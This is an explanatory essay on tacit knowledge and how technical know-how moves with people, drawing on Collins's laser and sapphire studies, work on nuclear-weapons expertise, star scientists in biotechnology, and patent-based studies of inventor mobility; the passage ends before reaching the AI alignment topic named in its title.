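# How know-how moves with people: tacit knowledge, star scientists and job mobility, and what they predict for alignment methods

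## What is tacit knowledge, and can a technique be copied from papers alone?

Technical know-how is the ability to make something work, such as growing a crystal, building a laser or getting a bacterium to produce a human protein. Part of it is in journal articles, patents and manuals, where anyone with the right training can read it. The rest is in the heads and hands of the people who do the work. Since the middle of the twentieth century, philosophers, sociologists and economists have tried to find out how large each part is, because this determines how a new technique spreads beyond the laboratory that developed it. If papers are enough, a company on another continent can take up the technique for the price of a journal subscription; otherwise, it has to hire someone who knows the technique or send someone to learn it.

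Tacit knowledge is know-how that its holder can use but has not put into words, and perhaps cannot. Codified knowledge is knowledge that somebody has written down in a form others can use, such as a paper, patent, manual or computer code. The word "tacit" in this sense comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts from everyday skills. A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to say how, and even while believing a wrong explanation of it. Polanyi argued that she relies on many small muscular movements while attending to the ride, and that she can no longer ride properly if she turns her attention to the movements themselves. He thought that recognising a face or diagnosing a disease works in the same way. A medical student cannot use a textbook's list of symptoms until he has learnt to apply it at the bedside.

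People can teach skills, but Polanyi argued that instructions always leave a gap. The pupil closes it by his own effort, discovering something the teacher could not tell him. Polanyi allowed that analysis can narrow this gap, so tacitness on his account comes in degrees. Motion studies, which break a skilled performance into its separate movements, make it possible to put into words some of what the performer could not, although a learner who has mastered every movement still has to find the knack of combining them.

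Technology transfer is the movement of a technique from its developers to an organisation that uses it, whether through a licence, a joint project, a visit or a new recruit. A knowledge spillover is a benefit that one party gets from another's knowledge without paying for it. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow gave an early account of why spillovers are hard to prevent. He pointed out that information often costs very little to pass on, so an inventor who sells it to one buyer creates a rival who can reproduce it. Buyers also cannot tell what the information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no reason to pay. Property rights help only in part, since it is hard to define an item of information sharply enough to own it. Arrow briefly added that personnel who change firms spread information as well. In his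 view, spillovers weaken the incentive to invent, but once an invention exists, the economy does best if everyone can use it.

The main property right in question is the patent, which a government grants for a limited time, commonly twenty years from the application. It lets the holder stop others from making, using or selling the invention. In return, the inventor must publish a description that would, at least in principle, let a skilled reader carry out the invention. Patents also refer to earlier patents and articles, and economists count these references, called patent citations, to trace where ideas went. If a firm in Boston cites a Stanford patent, for example, that patent may well have informed the firm's invention. The trace is imperfect because patent examiners add many of the citations, sometimes to documents the inventor never saw, and because know-how that nobody wrote down may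 leave no citation.

Arrow assumes that information, once produced, costs little to pass on. Harry Collins, a sociologist at the University of Bath, found an unusually good case for testing whether this is true of working techniques.

### Seven laboratories and one laser

A transversely excited atmospheric (TEA) laser is a carbon dioxide laser that runs at about ordinary air pressure. In the late 1960s many laboratories tried to get more power from gas lasers by raising the gas pressure. At anything but very low pressure, however, the electric current that should excite the gas evenly tends to form an arc instead. A Canadian defence laboratory solved this by sending the current across the laser's axis in pulses too short for an arc to build up. Its first device worked early in 1968, and the laboratory kept it secret until 1970. The equipment was fairly small and cost only £500 to £2,000,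 most of it for mirrors and instruments a laser laboratory would already own. Someone who had built one before could put together the simplest version in a few days.

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, chose this laser because it either worked or did not, so he could judge success without asking scientists whether they felt they had understood a paper. When he began, in the summer of 1971, no firm yet sold the device, so laboratories had to build their own. He found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to: two government establishments and five university departments.

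He found the laboratories by asking at each one for the names of others. This could miss a laboratory that had no contacts and worked only from the journals, which is the case that would have counted against his argument. He therefore also sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, went through applications to the Science Research Council, and looked up who had cited the original articles. None of these searches found another laboratory. The citation search found only one of the seven, which is a reason for caution when using citation counts to track the movement of know-how. He later interviewed staff at five North American laboratories that had helped pass the technique to Britain.

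Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports. Several had tried and failed, although about thirteen new articles citing the original one were appearing each quarter. One reason was that the early articles did little more than claim priority. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what one publishes is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough to let anyone else do it.

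A laboratory also could not learn to build the laser from an intermediary who had never built one. Every laboratory that passed on the skill already had a working laser. The direct evidence is thin, consisting of two reports of failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never made the device, though it fits the study's other findings.

Contact with a successful builder was necessary in all these cases, but it was not always enough. Laboratories often sent someone to look at a working laser, built their own, failed, and had to go back or telephone for more information, usually because the people who had succeeded did not know which features of their apparatus mattered. One laser turned out to depend on the inductance of a transformer, which everybody at the time thought insignificant. In another case the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of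 the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. One British laboratory found this impossible and lost perhaps six months and £2,000 trying. Meanwhile, a second British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American laboratory had built one using lengths of aluminium banister rail. A British group outside the seven built what was, as far as it could see, an exact copy of somebody else's laser, could not get it to run, and gave up.

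The kind of contact that passes on know-how matters for the later question of hiring. Collins listed the twelve main transfers of information by which laboratories learned to build their early lasers. Four involved someone moving for a long period, as a visiting fellow, a student on placement or a guest worker. The other eight relied on visits and telephone calls between people who stayed in their posts. Even these took up much of the source's time. One of the inventors reckoned that he travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement, and that his own development programme stood still throughout.

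Some know-how failed to spread because laboratories deliberately withheld it. Nearly all of them told Collins that they were open to anyone, and none refused a visitor outright, but several showed only part of the apparatus, or answered every question and volunteered nothing, knowing that a visitor would not think to ask about the details that mattered. University departments withheld the most from one another because they felt they were competing. The British laboratory that helped most freely was the defence establishment, which was so far ahead that it had no reason to fear competition.

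Collins did not rule out that somebody could build the laser from publications, or without them, since two European laboratories were at most six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version. He also thought his example was unusually favourable to his thesis. The field was new, so the scientists had learned little of the relevant skill in their training, and the work was experimental, so the skill could be seen in physical objects.

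### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

A quarter of a century later, Collins found a case with a longer delay and a less familiar technique. It involved measuring the quality factor, or Q, of sapphire. Q measures how slowly vibration dies away in a material, so a bell that rings for a long time after one blow has a high Q. Physicists designing gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with as high a Q as possible, because such mirrors add less noise. Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature for some twenty years. Groups at Stanford, Caltech, Glasgow and Perth in Australia tried to match this, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had measured a Q above about 50 million. Some in the West had begun to doubt the Russian figures, or to suspect that the Russians had special crystals.

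In the experiment, a sapphire cylinder a few centimetres long hangs in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber. An electric field sets it ringing, and a laser tracks how fast the ringing fades. Friction in the thread, at the clamp that holds it or against the remaining air drains energy and makes the crystal look worse than it is, so the skill lies in keeping these losses close to zero.

Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, followed how the Glasgow group learned the measurement. In the summer of 1998 some members spent a week in Moscow, and soon after a Russian physicist worked in Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced a high reading. The visitor left a piece of sapphire behind, and in three weeks, using twenty different suspensions, the group reached a Q of about 20 million. When they wrote to ask what was wrong, the visitor checked his notebooks and replied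 that this piece was not as good as he had said. He returned in the summer of 1999 with another crystal, and after another week the group measured a Q of over 100 million. American-grown sapphire gave a similar result, so the high reading did not depend on Russian crystals. A member of the Glasgow team then repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present. The technique had moved from Moscow to Glasgow to California with people who had done it or watched it done.

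Most of what the group learned by watching is easy to state afterwards. The Russian kept the suspension very short, which made the thread less likely to vibrate in sympathy with the crystal. He did his trial runs at a poorer vacuum, which halved the pumping time and let him do many more of them. He used fine silk thread where Glasgow had used steel piano wire, and he greased it, sometimes by drawing it across the bridge of his nose, which works only for people with the right skin. Above all, he was patient. The Glasgow physicists had tended to accept a Q value once several runs agreed, but he would go on for days, changing one thing after another by tiny amounts, before he believed it.

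Some of this was already in print. A book by the Moscow group, published in English in 1985, states that a fatty film such as pork fat matters where the thread touches the crystal, and one of its diagrams shows a very short suspension. But as Collins remarks, a reader could easily have taken the diagram for a sketch. A reader also couldn't tell from a sentence about pork fat how much to use or how much depends on it.

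Personal contact passed on confidence as well as technique. After a few days in Moscow, the Glasgow group was sure that the Russian results were real, although it had not seen a single high reading, and that conviction kept it going through months of failure. Knowing that a hard experiment can work helps a lot when someone is trying to copy it, because otherwise each failure is a reason to stop.

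Contact with the Russians may not have been essential. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly mentioned an independent replication with a tungsten wire, and an American group had measured high Q values in glass by an entirely different method. A competent laboratory can sometimes work out for itself a technique it cannot copy. Contact saves time, though in this case the transfer still took two Russian visits and most of a year.

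### Could the know-how for nuclear weapons disappear?

If part of a technique exists only in people, it can be lost when they are gone. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi (1995) argued that if weapons design stopped, and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in "an important (though qualified) sense" have been uninvented. A later government could develop them again, but the work would look more like reinventing them than copying them.

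MacKenzie and Spinardi's historical evidence is that states were slow to build an atomic bomb even when they had the design. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb that the United States was about to test. Soviet designers tried simply to copy it, with Stalin's full backing, and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken over the original. Britain also began by copying, but took longer than the original project and ended with a significantly different design. Their newspaper summary of the argument, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, adds what American weapons designers told them in interviews. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers left, and they insisted that even computer programs of up to a million lines did not replace their judgement.

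These comparisons are weaker evidence than they first seem. As MacKenzie and Spinardi say themselves, much of the Soviet effort went into producing plutonium in a country wrecked by war, so the four years reflect industrial capacity as well as missing skill. The British case fits the argument awkwardly, because Britain was slow even though it had people as well as documents, including several scientists who had worked on the American bomb. A few experienced people may carry only their own piece of a job that had required several thousand staff at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that a state willing to take shortcuts could probably build a crude device fairly quickly.

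Laboratories also try to keep know-how from being lost. Gusterson (2005) describes weapons scientists who, after testing ended, tried to train successors on simulated tests and went back to results from the 1950s and 1960s left in filing cabinets. Some of the old knowledge was on paper, but the laboratories risked losing the ability to make sense of it.

### Unwritable, unwritten and secret

Know-how can be missing from a paper because nobody could write it down, because nobody took the trouble or noticed there was anything to write, or because the people who know it prefer to keep it to themselves. The usual definitions of tacit knowledge don't separate what cannot be written down from what simply hasn't been. Collins defines it as things that scientists can pass on by personal contact but that "cannot be, or have not been" set out in words and diagrams. MacKenzie and Spinardi, whose definition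 is quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, write of knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be)" formulated explicitly. Stephen Gourlay, of Kingston Business School, found that the wider literature used the term even more loosely. In *'Tacit knowledge'*, he counted eight different uses of the phrase in empirical research, some of which covered things people knew quite explicitly, and he proposed keeping it for cases where people clearly acted on knowledge they were unaware of.

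In his sapphire study, Collins distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that a laboratory visit can convey. Concealed knowledge is what experimenters won't reveal or journals have no room to print. Mismatched salience occurs when the two sides attend to different things, so one doesn't think to mention what the other doesn't think to ask. Ostensive knowledge is what a person can show but can't easily put into words, such as how much grease is enough. Unrecognised knowledge consists of habits that make the experiment work without anyone realising it. Uncognisable knowledge is the kind we use in speaking our native language. People acquire it only by growing into a community, and it may never be possible to explain.

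Only the last of these cannot be written down at all, and Collins found that it played no major part in the sapphire case, because physicists in Moscow and Glasgow already shared the general language of their science. This is a weaker claim than the one he made in 1974, that all knowledge consists in part of tacit rules which "may be impossible to formulate in principle". That may be true as philosophy, but nearly everything that stopped the laser builders and the Glasgow group could be put into words once someone had noticed it, such as the advice to watch the transformer, not to worry about the machining, or to shorten the thread. The rest is judging amounts and degrees, which a minute's demonstration teaches better than a written page.

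All three conditions look the same from outside. People fail with the paper alone, then succeed after meeting someone who knows the technique. A study can therefore find that contact helped without finding out why. The difference matters because the conditions lead to different forecasts. If the know-how cannot be written down, an organisation that wants the technique will always need a practitioner, however much others publish, and the know-how can be lost when practitioners retire.

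If tacit knowledge is merely unwritten, people are needed only temporarily to pass it on. Collins lists the ways in which a difficult procedure becomes routine: visitors notice what the hosts overlooked, science advances and explains the habit, the skill spreads until most people in the field have it, or someone builds the procedure into a machine. The TEA laser was already becoming routine while he was studying it. Two Canadian firms had begun to make the device, and one British laboratory bought one after failing to build its own. A journal had also printed an article with scale drawings, lists of part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. An American laboratory that set out to follow the article still began by telephoning its authors, who persuaded the laboratory to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. Collins did not yet know how the attempt had ended.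 As a simple improvement, he later suggested that experimenters report how many tries a result took them, and how many it still takes, so that others know how long to persevere.

Secret know-how is different again because it stays put when sharing it would go against the holder's interests. An organization can get it by hiring the holder, but a contract, a change in the competition or generosity could also lead the holder to share it. Better technical writing won't help while people have a reason to hold back. Legal barriers can stop people from sharing secrets, but not from passing on habits they don't know they have.

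All of this rests on a few small case studies: one laser in seven laboratories, one measurement on one material, and a few national weapons programmes that differed in much besides their access to people. Sociologists chose these examples because copying was hard, so the cases leave out the many methods that readers learned from a journal without trouble. They explain how know-how can depend on people, but not how often it does or how much money is involved. Answering those questions takes data on many scientists and firms, and some measure of success. Biotechnology offered all of these from the 1970s onwards. It also had techniques with what economists call natural excludability, meaning that a technique is protected, without any legal right, for as long as outsiders can learn it only by working with those who know it.

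## What did star scientists do for the biotechnology industry?

In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford University, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, and two colleagues published a method for moving genes between organisms. An enzyme cuts open a small ring of bacterial DNA, leaving short loose ends. The same enzyme leaves matching ends on DNA from another organism, so the foreign piece fits into the gap, and a second enzyme seals the join to make recombinant DNA. Some bacteria then take up the altered ring and copy it every time they divide. With further work, a bacterium carrying a human gene will produce the human protein, so companies could hope to grow drugs such as insulin.

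*The commercial roots of the genomic commons* describes how Niels Reimers, Stanford's director of technology licensing, urged the two scientists to apply for patents, and how Boyer and the venture capitalist Robert Swanson founded Genentech in 1976. By 1990 about 700 American firms were active in biotechnology, up from almost none in 1975. Although anyone could read the 1973 article and Stanford licensed the patents to many firms, only a fairly small number of scientists still seemed able to use the method. Lynne Zucker, a sociologist, and Michael Darby, an economist, both at the University of California, Los Angeles, set out to explain why, and to find out what those scientists did for the firms.

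### Why reading the article was not enough

In *Intellectual Capital and the Birth of U.S. Biotechnology Enterprises*, Zucker, Darby and Brewer (1994) argued that gene splicing had natural excludability in its early years because newcomers had to learn it at the bench. In *Intellectual Capital and the Firm*, Zucker, Darby and Armstrong (1994) concluded that a firm wanting to use the discovery must therefore secure the services of particular scientists.

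Zucker, Darby and Armstrong's *Commercializing Knowledge* (2001) gives the fullest account of how this happens. At first only one person or a small team understands a discovery, so the knowledge is scarce. If it is close to what colleagues already know, the discoverers can describe it with existing terms, formulas and machines and pass it on in a lecture or an article. The further it is from existing knowledge, the more of it stays tacit. Scarcity and tacitness together produce natural excludability, and if the know-how is commercially valuable, its holders can earn far more than it cost them to learn.

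Someone could end this advantage by writing a usable recipe, but that takes time, and the people able to do it have little reason to. Before anyone knows what a discovery is worth, too few people want the recipe to justify writing it. Later, nobody bothers to write one for a discovery that proved to be worth little, and the few scientists who understand a valuable one gain more by using it in new research. Zucker and her colleagues concluded that the average discovery never gets a recipe, and that valuable ones get one only after a delay, called the codification lag, which tends to be longer the more valuable the discovery is. In the meantime, newcomers learn by working in a team with someone who already has the know-how.

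The advantage wears off as the newcomers teach others. Once any good graduate school teaches the technique, a scientist who knows it earns only the normal return on a scientific education. This happened quickly with recombinant DNA, and by the end of the 1980s finding a new gene sequence was no longer enough for a doctorate at a major American university. *Star scientists and institutional transformation* (Zucker and Darby, 1996) estimates that the leading scientists' know-how had extraordinary value for some 10 to 15 years after 1973.

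Part of this theory fits badly with an example in the 1994 paper. High-temperature superconductors, ceramics that carry current without resistance at much higher temperatures than earlier materials could, broke with existing physics about as sharply as gene splicing broke with existing biology. But any competent chemist could make them, so publication set off an international race and the discoverers had no lasting hold on the technique. Tacitness therefore seems to depend much more on how new the laboratory work is than on how surprising the idea is. The argument for a codification lag rests on incentives, and Zucker and her colleagues did not measure how long codification took. When knowledge is valuable, toolmakers and textbook writers have a reason to codify it too. For example, two Canadian firms began selling the TEA laser while university laboratories were still struggling to build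 one.

The evidence that people learned recombinant DNA at the bench is mostly indirect. Zucker and her colleagues used GenBank, a public database of DNA sequences that records the articles reporting them, and found that 81% of new authors first appeared in it as coauthors of someone already listed. New authors also wrote papers exclusively among themselves 36% less often than established authors did. We would expect both findings if newcomers needed a teacher. But students in most laboratory sciences first publish with their supervisors, so the 81% would be more informative if compared with the same figure for a field with routine methods.

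Inventors could not describe exactly how to recreate a new cell line, so patent rules let them deposit a living sample in an approved store, which would release it when the patent expired. Written instructions were not enough in that case, but a sample could partly replace a teacher.

Scientists also seem to have kept the technique to themselves on purpose. The 1994 paper estimated that the odds of two co-authors of a sequence article working at the same institution fell by about 6% a year between 1967 and 1990. Zucker and her colleagues took this to mean that scientists guarded the know-how while it was valuable and relaxed as its value fell. But collaboration between institutions may have become more common in other sciences too, which would explain some of the decline without secrecy. If Zucker and her colleagues are right, the barrier around the technique was partly deliberate secrecy,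 so calling it "natural" is an overstatement.

### Did firms appear where the scientists were?

To identify these scientists and find out whether they mattered for industry, Zucker and the psychologist Marilynn Brewer counted genetic-sequence discoveries, in which a laboratory worked out the order of the chemical units in a stretch of DNA. They defined a star scientist as anyone who had reported more than 40 such discoveries by early 1990, or had written 20 or more articles reporting them. They included the article criterion because some genes were harder to sequence than others. They stopped the count in 1990 because machines were about to make sequencing easy.

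There were 327 star scientists worldwide. Hess and Rothaermel report in *Intellectual Human Capital and the Emergence of Biotechnology* that these stars made up 0.75% of the authors in GenBank and wrote 17.3% of the articles.

Databases at the time recorded only the first author's address, while the head of a biology laboratory is usually listed last. To locate the stars, the team therefore collected more than 4,000 articles by hand and noted every author's institution. They divided the United States into 183 economic areas, each made up of a city and the surrounding counties that depend on it. For every year from 1976 to 1989, they counted the new biotechnology enterprises in each area, including new firms and new units of existing companies. A star counted as active in an area in a given year if he or she had published at least three sequence articles in the three years ending with that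 year.

The 1994 paper then estimated a Poisson regression, a standard method for counts of events, in which the logarithm of the expected number of events depends on the characteristics of each place. Up to 1985 its main result looks like this:

log λ = 0.394 S − 0.016 S² + other terms

Here λ is the expected number of new enterprises in an area in a year, and S is the number of active stars there. The other terms cover the stars' collaborators, top-rated university departments, scientists with federal grants, venture capital firms, employment, earnings and the cost of capital. The coefficients imply that an area with one active star could expect about 46% more new enterprises than an otherwise similar area with none. Each additional star added less, and the gain from another star fell to zero at about twelve. These coefficients come from the 1994 draft. The *American Economic Review* published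 a revised version in 1998, and Grabmeier, in *Biotech Firms Develop Where Star Scientists Worked, Study Shows*, reported that it found the same pattern, with firms in 1990 clustered around the places where the leading researchers had worked in 1980.

For 1986 to 1989 the coefficients fall to 0.034 and −0.004, so a first star was associated with only about 3% more new enterprises. The theory implies such a decline, since many more people knew the technique by then. The stars' collaborators became more important in those years, perhaps because they supplied the new firms with staff. But a crowded market could also have contributed to the decline in the stars' coefficients, since new enterprises in the same data became rarer as the national total of existing ones grew.

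Venture capital firms raise money from investors and put it into young companies. When Zucker and colleagues included only economic variables in their regression, each additional venture capital firm in an area was associated with about 1.7% more new biotechnology enterprises a year. When they added the stars and the universities, each additional firm was associated with about 2.8% fewer. This was the most surprising coefficient, because many observers thought that venture capital firms determined where biotechnology grew up.

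They suggested that areas rich in venture capital might have had fewer but larger companies. They doubted this explanation, because the coefficient was just as negative for new units of existing companies, which venture capital does not normally finance. Strong universities and venture capital firms were also often in the same places, so it is hard to separate their effects in a regression.

A more cautious reading of the negative coefficient is that venture capital looked important in earlier work because it was plentiful where the scientists were. The coefficient is not good evidence that venture capital kept firms away, because the variable counts venture capital firms as of 1981 at the latest and does not measure how much money they invested. In the 2001 study, which recorded how much money each company received, companies that received more had more patents. Researchers for the Public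 Policy Institute of California also concluded that good ideas were harder to find in biotechnology than the money to develop them. Over 40% of the 618 founders of venture-backed firms they counted were university professors.

Venture capital may have had more effect on what kind of enterprises formed than on where they formed. In the United States, 74% of biotechnology enterprises started as independent firms, compared with 5% in Japan, which had no significant venture capital industry.

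### Writing an article together

Firms near star scientists could have benefited from knowledge the scientists gave away in seminars and conversations (a knowledge spillover) or from help the firms paid for. The team could not tell the two apart using data on areas, so it looked at individual firms and the articles their employees wrote.

Their first study, of California, found that firms near universities with productive stars had more products in development, but the whole advantage came from firms whose own scientists had published with those stars (summarised in Zucker and Darby, 1998, *Entrepreneurs, Star Scientists, and Biotechnology*).

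The 2001 paper extended this to 342 firms across the country and followed them from 1976 to 1991. Zucker and colleagues sorted the stars' articles separately for each firm. An article was "linked" if a star employed elsewhere wrote it with one of the firm's employees, "affiliated" if the star worked for the firm, and "untied" if the star had no connection with the firm but worked at a university or institute in the same area. They also counted all the articles that each firm's employees wrote with academics at the 112 American universities with the most federal research money.

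The table below converts their coefficients into percentages. The last column shows the extra gain from a linked article when the regression also includes collaborations with all 112 universities, so it measures what a star adds beyond an ordinary professor at a leading university. An asterisk means the estimate differs from zero at the 5% level or better.

| Outcome for the firm | Each linked star article | Each 100 untied star articles nearby | Extra gain from a star over an ordinary collaborator |
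|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | +9%* | +1% | +2%* |
| Patents weighted by later citations | +9%* | −1%* | +5%* |
| Products in development | +10%* | +3% | −2% |
| Human therapies and vaccines in development | +11%* | +14%* | −3%* |
| Products on the market | +7%* | −10%* | +9%* |
| Human therapies and vaccines on the market | +11%* | +3% | +3% |
| Employees in 1994 | +13%* | +16%* | −1% |

Firms with more linked articles did better on every measure. For patents, the untied articles had almost no effect, which supports the view that firms gained from working with stars, not just from having them nearby.

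The other rows are less clear. An area typically had well over a hundred untied articles, so a small coefficient on each can add up. For human therapies in development, a firm one standard deviation above the average in untied articles had about a fifth more products, almost the same gain as for linked articles. Zucker and colleagues accurately describe the effect of untied articles as either insignificant or switching between positive and negative, but some knowledge may still have reached neighbouring firms without a contract.

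The last column shows how unstable the star effect becomes when the regression also includes ordinary collaborations. Nearly every linked star article also counts as a collaboration with a leading university, so the regression cannot easily separate the two. Stars have a clear extra effect in the patent data, which have 3,152 yearly observations, but not in the product and employment data, which have one observation per firm. Even the patent data contain less information than their size suggests, because they record running totals for the same firms year after year.

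These results also rest on few articles. The reported averages imply that the 342 firms had about 96 linked articles by 1990, 20 of them at one firm. They had about 171 affiliated articles, 139 of them at a single firm. The coefficient on affiliated articles turns negative in several of the fuller regressions. For the patent results, the team attributed this to the special circumstances of one or two firms.

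Zucker and Darby's *Virtuous Circles of Productivity* reports that for every nine articles an academic star wrote with a firm's scientists, the firm had about three more products in development, one more on the market and 1,550 more employees. The employment figure needs the most caution, because a few very large companies can shift any estimate expressed in numbers of people. In the 2001 data, the average firm had 926 employees and the largest had 110,400. The 2001 paper used the logarithm of employment, which reduces this problem.

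### Professors with two jobs

Most companies gained the know-how through joint work with professors who kept their university jobs, so these results are not a case for hiring stars away from universities. Most of the stars who worked with firms were academics, and most of the scientists behind the joint articles were both university professors and leaders or laboratory heads at a company. Excluding the one firm with 139 affiliated articles, linked articles outnumber affiliated ones by about three to one. Some stars did leave universities, which employed all of the active American stars at the start but fewer than half by the end of the 1980s. By then the rest worked in research institutes, hospitals and firms.

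The stars were paid for this work. In 1994 Jeff Armstrong, an economist on the team, telephoned a random sample of linked stars in California. He found that most had founded their firm or held a significant share of it, and that their contracts typically barred them from working with competitors. Zucker and colleagues concluded that the firms succeeded because stars took charge of their discoveries, not because knowledge leaked out of universities.

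The contracts also complicate the theory, because their exclusivity clauses don't show that the stars' know-how was tacit. Such a clause keeps a star from teaching a rival, which is equally useful to a firm whether the know-how moves only with the star or could easily be written down. The contracts show only that the stars had something worth paying for.

Comparing countries helps to separate the effect of joint work from that of proximity. Zucker and Darby report that Japanese national university professors could not start firms on the side, so companies sent employees to work in the professors' laboratories. Joint work with a star seemed to help a Japanese firm about as much as an American one, but the benefit was far less local, since a company could send staff from anywhere in the country. That is hard to explain if firms learned mainly from seminars and gossip near the campus. In Europe,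 many stars worked in national research institutes, whose rules could keep them from working with companies. Europe had a substantial share of the world's stars but fewer than 10% of the stars who had published as employees of a firm or with its employees.

### Firms and stars chose each other

None of these studies assigned stars to firms at random, so successful firms may have attracted the best scientists. Zucker, Darby and the economist Maximo Torero found that academic stars were more likely to publish with a firm for the first time if other scientists cited their work often, if more of their co-authors worked at other institutions, if more firms were nearby, and if neighbouring stars had become more productive after forming such ties. Firms wanted the most productive scientists, and a scientist with several offers would presumably choose a promising firm. The association between joint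 articles and success must therefore partly reflect how firms and scientists chose each other, as well as whatever the stars contributed.

Stars who had worked for firms and held patents received 9.17 times as many citations a year as stars with no patents or firm ties. To find out whether this was only because firms picked the best people, Zucker and Darby compared the same scientists before, during and after their involvement with firms. Stars published more during their involvement, and other scientists cited those articles more often. A fixed difference in talent can't explain these increases, but firms may have approached scientists just when their work was going well.

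The area study is less vulnerable to reversed cause and effect because it also related the number of enterprises in 1990 to the number of stars active between 1976 and 1980, before most of the firms existed. Each additional early star was associated with about 46% more enterprises. Something else about an area could still have attracted both stars and firms, such as an established pharmaceutical industry, which the team could not measure satisfactorily. Events that scientists did not choose, such as expulsions and sudden deaths, allow a stronger test of cause.

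Joint articles are also an imperfect measure of joint work. Boyer had a policy of never publishing a sequence article as a Genentech employee or with one, so the measure leaves out his work for the company he co-founded. The count may also reflect whether a firm lets its scientists publish. Hess and Rothaermel cite evidence that scientists accept about $14,000 less in annual salary to work where they can publish. A firm that allows publication may therefore attract better staff at the same cost, and would also produce more joint articles.

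Another possibility is that famous scientists help a firm by making it look credible to investors. Firms with ties to stars went public sooner and raised more money when they did, which fits this explanation as well as the transfer of know-how does. Zucker and colleagues replied that almost every scientist in a senior management post had held it since the company began, so firms had not recruited them to make a share offering more attractive. But a famous founder can reassure investors from the start, so this answers only part of the objection.

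### Other industries and other scientists

The strongest results come from one industry, biotechnology, in which university scientists had made the founding discovery and patents mattered a great deal. The same research group reported in a 2001 summary that the location of top scientists also predicted where American firms entered the semiconductor industry, and that firms that worked with these scientists obtained more and better patents. Semiconductors are a useful comparison because companies did much of the important early research themselves, though a replication by the same researchers is weaker support than an independent one.

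In *Star Scientists, Innovation and Regional and National Immigration* (2007), Zucker and Darby widened the test to 5,401 of the most-cited scientists in many fields and followed their careers from 1981 to 2004. Firms were more likely to enter a field where more of its stars worked, both across American regions and across the 25 leading countries in science and technology. Zucker and Darby concluded that entry depended on the scientists themselves rather than on their published discoveries. But a high citation count does not show that a scientist has know-how that others cannot get from reading. Highly cited scientists also bring grants, students and colleagues, any of which could attract firms, so this result is better evidence that eminent people matter than that tacit knowledge does.

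Hess and Rothaermel collected the publication records of 284,302 scientists who worked for biotechnology and pharmaceutical firms between 1974 and 2006, most of them far from being stars. They argue that earlier research had neglected the non-stars, and they cite Furukawa and Goto, who found that stars wrote a disproportionate share of a firm's articles while its other scientists turned the results into patents. On this account, the star produces new knowledge that is hard to pass on, and colleagues with less freedom to choose their projects put it into a form that the firm can own and use. Hess and Rothaermel also note research suggesting that some of a star's value depends on a particular firm or team and may be lost when the star moves.

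Every linked article has at least one of the firm's own scientists as an author, so a firm with nobody able to follow the star's work would have produced none. The 96 or so linked articles may therefore reflect the quality of the firm's staff as much as the star's help. They also leave out anyone who brought a technique to a company and never published there, as is probably true of many scientists and engineers who change employers.

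## Does an inventor who changes firms carry know-how along?

Most engineers and industrial scientists never become stars, but many change employers, and Arrow expected them to take information with them. To test this, economists need to know who moved and whether the new employer then made more use of what that person knew. Companies keep their personnel files private, and very few record where their engineers got their ideas. Economists can get rough answers to both questions from patents, which are public and list their inventors, their owner and the earlier patents they cite.

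### Reading job moves off patents

An engineer who appears on one company's patent in 1984 and another company's patent in 1988 has presumably changed jobs in between. Tracking thousands of inventors this way requires a lot of data cleaning, because two people can share a name, one person can file under slightly different names, and a company can appear under several spellings or belong to another company in the data. Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, therefore identified inventors by their addresses, co-inventors, fields and citations as well as their names. They also traced subsidiaries to their parent companies and had a research assistant check the apparent moves by hand, so that a takeover would not count as a job change.

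Patent data show a move only if the inventor patents both before and after it. Lenzi (2009), in *Patterns and determinants of skilled workers' mobility*, surveyed Italian inventors and found that their patents rarely reflected their careers and often understated how much they moved. A study of what happens after a move can use an incomplete list of moves, but the missing inventors may differ from the rest. Singh and Agrawal give two examples. Leaving out a recruit who stopped patenting because she now manages and teaches others makes hiring look less useful than it was, while leaving out one who stopped because her knowledge had gone out of date makes it look more useful.

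The date of a move is also uncertain, since it can fall anywhere between the inventor's last patent at the old firm and the first at the new one. Singh and Agrawal dropped the moves where this gap was longer than four years, about 30% of the total. They dated each remaining move to the start of the calendar year containing the gap's midpoint, and they estimate that this date is off by at most a year for about two-thirds of those moves.

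### What a citation can show

Researchers use patent citations to judge whether the new employer drew on what the recruit knew. Singh and Agrawal compare a citation to a doctoral student's references to her supervisor's papers. The references show that she built on the supervisor's ideas, although she may have learned them by working alongside the supervisor rather than by reading the papers. A citation alone therefore can't show whether an idea spread through documents or through a person, so researchers have to compare citations with people's moves between firms.

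They also need a benchmark, because patents cite one another for many reasons that have nothing to do with contact. The usual benchmark comes from Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1993), *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations*, which tested whether ideas spread more easily to nearby inventors. Counting local citations could not answer this. If half the world's semiconductor inventors worked in one country, about half the citations to that country's semiconductor patents would come from inside it even if distance made no difference.

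Their solution was to match every citing patent with a control patent, meaning one from the same broad field and about the same date that did not cite the original. They then compared how often each kind came from the same place as the original patent:

localisation = share of citing patents from the same place − share of control patents from the same place

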